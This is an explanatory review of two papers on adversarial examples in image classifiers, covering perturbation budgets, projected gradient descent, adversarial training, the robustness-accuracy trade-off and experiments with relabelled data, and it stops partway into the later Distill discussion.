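# Robustness, accuracy and non-robust features: "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" and "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"

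## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two papers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large collection of pictures. These networks are often very accurate on new pictures of the same kind. But someone who knows the weights can make the network return a wrong label, often with high confidence, by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a model get it wrong.

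The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who altered a series of photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* until a well-known network labelled them all "ostrich". Such deliberate changes are far more damaging than random noise. When the researchers added noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, a classifier still got about half of them right, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large made it get every digit wrong. They also observed transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another that was trained separately. The problem has persisted despite years of work on defences. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, mention stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs.

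Two papers from one group at MIT, with four authors in common, trace much of this weakness to the pictures themselves. In May 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that resistance to adversarial examples can conflict with accuracy on ordinary pictures, and proved that it does in a simple artificial task. In their account, a resistant network has to give up fragile patterns that help on ordinary pictures, and relies instead on patterns that fit human perception better.

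In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on patterns that do predict the labels of new pictures, but that people cannot see and an attacker can reverse. On this account, fixing a flaw in the network will not remove the vulnerability. The group tested the account by rebuilding and relabelling training sets, then debated it with critics in the online journal Distill.

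### What the attacker may change

An attacker who may replace an image of a cat with an image of a truck can change any classifier's answer, so the definition needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and each of the other 3,071 values can also change by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually quote it after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 then lets the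 attacker raise that one red value from 120 to about 247 if nothing else changes, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 each on the original 0 to 255 scale.

Both norms are stand-ins for "a person would not notice". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the first on the grounds that image files commonly store eight bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision. The budgets in later experiments are mostly larger than this. Human perception is also not exactly an $\ell_p$ norm, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. For example, a person would not notice a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can exceed either budget.

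*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "gets it wrong": the classifier gives the altered picture a different label from the one it gives the original, a label that is false of the altered picture, or a label that is false of the original. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation budget is too small to turn a cat into anything else.

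### How projected gradient descent finds a perturbation

Attacks use the same loss $L(x, y; \theta)$ as training, which grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of picture $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows whether raising each pixel value a little would raise the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient in a single step that moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

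Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y; \theta)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the budget with the nearest allowed one. For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. Suppose the random start moves the red value of 120 to 124, and the gradient for that value stays positive. The value goes to 126, then 128, then 130, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. Every other value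 changes at the same time, according to its own part of the gradient. The $\ell_2$ version moves a fixed distance along the gradient and shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label runs the same procedure to lower the loss for that label.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. A network that withstands PGD might therefore still fall to a stronger attack, and Tsipras and colleagues note that this had happened to many proposed defences.

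### Two training objectives and two accuracies

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered pictures small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[L(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the source of both training and test data. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

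$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate perturbation $\delta$ for each picture, with full knowledge of the weights.

Each step of adversarial training takes a small batch of training pictures and runs PGD on each one against the current network. It replaces the pictures with their perturbed versions and keeps the original labels. Then it computes the gradient of the loss on the perturbed pictures with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. The next step runs the attack afresh because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that under smoothness conditions the weight adjustment reduces the adversarial objective. Neural networks do not quite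 meet the conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice. The procedure requires extra computation, since seven PGD steps add seven gradient calculations to every update.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave a picture unchanged. A robust accuracy figure means little without the norm and $\varepsilon$ that define the budget. A figure obtained with PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower it.

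### What researchers believed before 2018

Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as a defect but differed over its cause. One proposed cause was overfitting, where a network learns chance patterns in its training pictures that do not recur in new ones. Tanay and Griffin developed a version of this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They supposed that real pictures occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. Without enough regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions during training), the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to that sheet. The classifier still separates the real pictures, but a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Transfer is hard to explain this way. Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks trained on separate halves of a data set shared many adversarial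 examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues asked why networks that overfit independently should agree on the same wrong label.

Their own explanation was that networks are too linear. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these invisible changes add up to about $96m$, whereas turning one value from black to white changes the score by about $m$. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues later objected that less linear classifiers had not turned out to be more robust.

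The third proposed explanation for adversarial examples was high dimension. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial data set and proved a bound that relates any classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. The bound rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set of reasonable size, so even a small region of errors is near almost every point. Real photographs may not be spread out in the way such theorems assume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that classes of real images become more tightly localised as resolution rises, which undercuts the assumption, but that adversarial examples still become easier to make. They leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible.

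None of these accounts implies a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Gilmer's bound, for instance, allows the nearest error to be further away when a model makes fewer errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe the accompanying hope that robustness might simply come with better, "bug-free" models.

Adversarial training was also widely expected to improve standard accuracy. Data augmentation commonly adds altered copies of training pictures, such as shifted ones, under their original labels. Adversarial training seemed to be the strongest form of this, since it adds the most confusing copy available. Goodfellow and colleagues found some evidence for this view on handwritten digits, where training on adversarial examples cut a network's error on unaltered test pictures from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. They also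 warned that adversarial training would worsen the fit of a model already too limited to fit its data.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues replaced the vague word "patterns" with definitions of what networks rely on. They consider two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function from a picture to a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A score for how furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that nobody has a name for.

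A feature is useful (formally, $\rho$-useful for some $\rho > 0$) if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

If most frog pictures in a collection show ponds and grass, the amount of green in the background is a useful feature for "frog", even though it isn't part of the animal.

A useful feature is robust ($\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$) if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

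$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The average is again over $\mathcal{D}$. The infimum represents the attacker, who reduces the feature's agreement with the true label as far as the budget allows. The shape of an animal's ears is plausibly a robust feature. If it equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can move it by only 0.1, a correlation of 0.9 remains. The green background is also robust by this definition, because a change of 8 steps out of 255 is too small to make a pond look like a carpet. So a person would not always accept a robust feature as a good reason for the label.

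A useful, non-robust feature has a correlation clearly above zero on unaltered pictures but does not satisfy the second inequality for any $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can push its average correlation below zero, so that it points to the wrong class. Suppose cat and dog fur differ in photographs by a very fine texture only two or three brightness steps deep. People wouldn't notice it, but a classifier could use it, and an attacker could overwrite it with the opposite texture. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels with weights $v$, the worst-case correlation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is the ordinary correlation minus $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the ordinary correlation is 0.5 and $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$ is 0.7, the worst-case correlation is $-0.2$. Features that combine a little evidence from each of thousands of pixels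 are the most vulnerable.

In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In a deep network, these features are the outputs of the penultimate layer. Standard training rewards the use of any useful feature, robust or not, while the adversarial objective penalises reliance on non-robust ones. Whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$, which people chose based on human perception. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon.

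Tsipras and colleagues call a network's gradients "human-aligned", and Engstrom and colleagues name "human-alignment" as the focus of the second paper. Both terms refer to perceptual alignment, which is agreement between what a network responds to and what people see. Neither term concerns a system's goals or values.

### The image sets

The experiments use three collections of images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each represented by 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains the 32-by-32 colour photographs used in the example above. Its ten classes include frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and guessing at random gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which adversarial training is difficult and takes a lot of computation. The MIT group made it by merging some of ImageNet's many classes into nine: dog,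 cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

The two papers set different budgets, here on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Image set | $\ell_\infty$ budget, Tsipras and colleagues | $\ell_2$ budget, Tsipras and colleagues | $\ell_2$ budget, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.5 | not used |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.314 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 1 | 3 |

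The MNIST budget of 0.3 is much larger than the others, and a person can see changes of that size, but the digits remain legible because they are almost pure black and white. Restricted ImageNet also calls for some care, because its classes are very uneven. Of the 203 original ImageNet classes that went into it, 118 are dog breeds and only five are cats. If each original class supplies about the same number of test pictures, a program that always answers "dog" is right on roughly 58% of them.

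## Does robustness cost accuracy? Proof and measurement

### A task where the two conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness can cost accuracy by constructing a task in which it must. Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and $d+1$ numbers that play the part of pixels:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

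The first number is a strong clue to the label, and the other $d$ are weak ones. Each weak clue is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean has the same sign as the label and a small magnitude $\eta$.

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of one weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01. The average's mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that outputs the sign of the average has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

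An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature, which moves the centre of each bell curve from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average is then centred three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so robust accuracy is about 0.1%. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn $1$ into $-1$.

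A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the conflict. Theorem 2.1 of the paper states that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad \text{when } \varepsilon \ge 2\eta.$$

The proof uses the attack just described. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples where $x_1$ matches the label, and $B$ its error rate where $x_1$ does not match. The overall error rate is $pA + (1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$. Shifting the weak features by $2\eta$ gives them exactly the distribution of the opposite class. An attacked example with a correct $x_1$ therefore looks just like an unaltered example of the opposite class with an incorrect $x_1$. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would have got the unaltered one wrong, which happens at rate $B$. In the same way, it gets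 attacked examples with an incorrect $x_1$ right at rate $A$. Its accuracy under this attack is

$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half.

With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it. More training data would not raise these limits, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

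A second theorem compares standard and adversarial training. If the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 here), standard training of a common type of linear classifier gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives $p$ for both accuracies. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation is below a threshold that depends on the budget.

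The argument works only if $p < 1$. If $x_1$ always matched the label, a classifier that used only $x_1$ would have perfect standard and robust accuracy. So the theorem is relevant to photographs only if their robust features are not enough to classify them perfectly.

### What adversarial training cost in 2019

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on real images at several perturbation budgets. Each cell below gives the accuracy after standard training, then after adversarial training.

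| Image set and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | 99.31% → 99.36% | 29.45% → 95.05% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 99.31% → 97.37% | 0.00% → 89.92% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 99.31% → 99.41% | 94.67% → 97.70% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 92.20% → 89.64% | 0.99% → 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 92.20% → 79.57% | 0.00% → 41.93% |
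| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 20/255 | 92.20% → 91.77% | 45.60% → 84.70% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 320/255 | 92.20% → 75.75% | 3.30% → 39.76% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowered standard accuracy by almost 13 points. With the smallest $\ell_2$ budget, it lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point and raised robust accuracy by 39 points. On MNIST, small budgets did not lower standard accuracy. The apparent gains amount to five or ten of the 10,000 test digits, too few to count as a benefit.

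The losses in standard accuracy might have come from training only on altered pictures. To check, the group filled half of each training batch with unaltered ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

When training pictures were scarce, adversarial training did raise standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and more weakly on the photographs. As the training sets grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a network with few examples can't learn the task well anyway, so the extra constraint of robustness keeps it from worse solutions.

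### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

These measurements show that a particular training method reduces accuracy, but not that every method of training for robustness must. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" includes a drawing of a two-feature task where one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training misses this classifier because the second feature also predicts the label, which pulls the boundary towards a position that an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training ignores that feature and finds the perfect classifier without losing accuracy.

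Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image sets are like this. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance between training pictures was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In Restricted ImageNet it was 0.180, or 36 times the budget of 0.005, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were also well separated.

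Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two possible pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than $r$. The classifier finds the possible picture nearest to its input and chooses that picture's class. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the nearest cat picture and at least $2r$ from any picture of another class. After an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from a cat picture and more than $r$ from any picture of another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". They concluded from this that the trade-off on image tasks is not intrinsic.

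The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that its condition holds. The theorem needs separation between all possible pictures, and Yang and colleagues measured it only between the pictures in a sample. They acknowledge the difference and reply that close pairs must at least be rare. But sampled points in high dimensions are almost always far apart. A sample from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. With the numbers used above, two examples from opposite classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Among 10,000 features, at least one will almost certainly differ by more than 4. Even the closest pair in a sample the size of CIFAR-10 would be that far apart, which is much more than twice the budget, or 0.12.

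Tsipras and colleagues had already answered the objection that a perfect classifier must exist because people seem to be one. They noted that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, the best networks may owe part of their accuracy to non-robust features, and adversarial training would remove that part. This reply is much weaker than the theorem because it attributes the loss of accuracy to how current networks classify. It is also compatible with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that current training methods are responsible for the loss.

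### Too little data

If a better classifier exists, adversarial training is failing to find it, and Yang and colleagues point to poor generalisation as the reason. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of the test pictures. Under attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 percentage points. They had some success with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of one variant of adversarial training from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.66%.

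Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how, when data is limited, adding examples can lower accuracy even if a perfect classifier exists and every added example has the correct label. A version of their simplest case has three inputs and a true rule that multiplies them by the weights $(1, 0, c)$ and sums the results. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$. Many rules fit it, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, $(0, 0, c)$. Adding the example $(1, 1, 0)$, with its correct value of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, c)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second input has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

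Correct information has made the predictions worse because the data didn't determine every weight, and the procedure chose the remaining ones badly. With enough examples to determine them all, the problem disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in standard accuracy between the two kinds of training narrowed as they added labelled images.

This result and that of Tsipras and colleagues, who saw the loss of accuracy appear as data grew, can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in a simple model with a weak attacker, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. With a strong enough attacker, it never closes. We therefore can't tell from a curve that is still falling whether it will reach zero.

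More data does reduce the cost in practice. Raghunathan and colleagues used a standard network to label 500,000 extra pictures, then ran adversarial training on the original and extra pictures together. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
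| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures helped standard training too, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The gap shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. For small budgets, the adversarially trained network with extra pictures had higher standard accuracy than a standard network without them. The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, training against the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

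### Where the gap stands now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader has 93.68% and 73.71%. Another model seemed to reach 75.28% robust accuracy until a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the leader has only 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy.

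The CIFAR-10 leader's standard accuracy is about one point below that of the standard network on the leaderboard, which scores 94.78%, but the comparison is unequal because the leader is a larger network and its training used 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models against better baselines. The table gives their average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points, first against a standard network of identical design, where a published figure exists, and then against the best standard model on record.

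| Image set and budget | Loss against same design | Loss against best standard model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The same-design column better measures how much standard accuracy is lost to adversarial training, although Bunzel took the baselines from published results instead of retraining the networks. The averages include old models, and newer ones do better. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. One ImageNet model beats the baseline for its design by 0.39 points, but that baseline uses an older training recipe. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and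 Attenuation* (2026) proposes a newer defence and still reports a modest loss of standard accuracy.

Some of the best compromises come from combining a robust network with an accurate one. On CIFAR-100, one such mixture has 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy, almost eight points above the leader in standard accuracy and less than one point below it in robust accuracy. Much of the current loss of accuracy therefore comes from using a single network for both jobs.

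### How far scale can go, and how people do

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, data size and data quality. The formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the training runs and assume that methods stay the same.

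To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the group tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46% if people got all the other pictures right. This is probably generous, since the attack targeted the network and not the people. The team judged 727 pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly show the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class. With invalid pictures removed, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

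The sample was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team and had a stake in the result, but the result bears on the dispute over whether robustness inherently reduces accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues had argued that people are an accurate and robust classifier by definition, because the perturbations are imperceptible. At 8/255 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, some perturbations are evidently perceptible. A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would therefore fall short of 100% robust accuracy at this perturbation size, so part of the remaining shortfall comes from the test itself. This doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which people and standard networks both classify well.

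### Medical images

Standard accuracy is measured on test images from the same source as the training images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied what happens when the sources differ. They used five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For each set they trained one network normally, one adversarially at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and one on images relabelled so that only non-robust features predicted the label. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

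On the tissue slides, the standard network scored 88.55%, the adversarially trained network 76.08% and the network limited to non-robust features 59.24%. Guessing would score 11%. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74%, while the others fell to almost zero.

The order changed when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell to 24.89% for the standard network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. On the retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. Adversarial training gave the best result on every dataset except the chest X-rays. A hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images might therefore get more correct answers from the network with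 the lower standard accuracy. But the corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not try training the standard networks on corrupted images, which takes less computation than adversarial training and could narrow the difference.

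## Experiments that rebuild or relabel the training data

Accuracy figures show how much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust, but not which patterns it has learned. Ilyas and colleagues investigated those patterns by using standard training but changing the training images and labels.

### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network

If a training set contained only robust features, standard training on it ought to produce a robust network. Nobody can delete features from a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Write $g(x)$ for the outputs of its penultimate layer when it receives picture $x$. To rebuild a picture $x$ of a frog, they took another training picture at random, say a truck, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps to solve

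$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" labels the altered truck picture $x_r$ "frog", because the robust network's features respond to it roughly as they do to the frog picture. The rest of $x_r$ comes from the original truck picture, which was chosen at random, so it should carry no information about the label, assuming the gradient steps change no other features.

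The group then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary images. As a control, they also rebuilt the original images using a standard network as the filter. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with perturbation budgets measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
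| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the changed images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20%, even though the training included no adversarial examples. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no ingredient of standard training, such as the network design or the optimiser, can be the whole cause of vulnerability, since the same ingredients produced a partly robust network on different data. Adversarial training still gives much higher robust accuracy, at 82.48%.

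### Pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues next left the pictures almost unchanged and replaced the labels. They trained a standard network, chose a target class for each training picture, and used PGD to perturb the picture towards that class by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm. They stored the result under the target label. In the random-label dataset, $D_{rand}$, the target is a random class. In the shifted-label dataset, $D_{det}$, it is the next class in a fixed order, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". Nearly all the labels in $D_{rand}$ and all the labels in $D_{det}$ look wrong to a person.

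New networks trained on these datasets nevertheless classified many unaltered test pictures correctly:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label ($D_{rand}$) | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label ($D_{det}$) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a clearer test than Restricted ImageNet, where always answering "dog" scores about 58%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, the networks scored 55% after training on $D_{rand}$ and 44% after training on $D_{det}$, so they had not only adapted to quirks of the usual test set.

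$D_{det}$ is the stronger evidence, despite its lower scores. The earlier ear-shape feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. In $D_{rand}$ the labels start out unrelated to ear shape, but the attack pushes each picture's ear shape 0.1 towards its new label. That creates a correlation of 0.1, so a network could learn something true about cats and dogs from a robust feature.

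In a two-class version of $D_{det}$, every cat is labeled "dog". The attack lowers the value of the cat's ear-shape feature only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature's correlation with the new label is $-0.9$. A network that learns from ear shape will therefore classify cats as dogs at test time. It can classify the test images correctly only by learning from features whose sign the attack has reversed.

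The group also made both datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network. That network barely uses non-robust features, so perturbations of the same size do little to them. Accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels fell to 25.2% for $D_{rand}$ and 5.8% for $D_{det}$.

These results also suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If non-robust features belong to the data, separately trained networks will pick up many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a $D_{det}$ made with one of them, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. With five designs the evidence is only suggestive, but an account based on overfitting would not predict this pattern.

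### Leaks and contaminated features

In August 2019 Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of the commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Each wrote new code for the relabelling experiment and got it to work, and no attempted replication failed. The remaining disagreement was about what the results meant.

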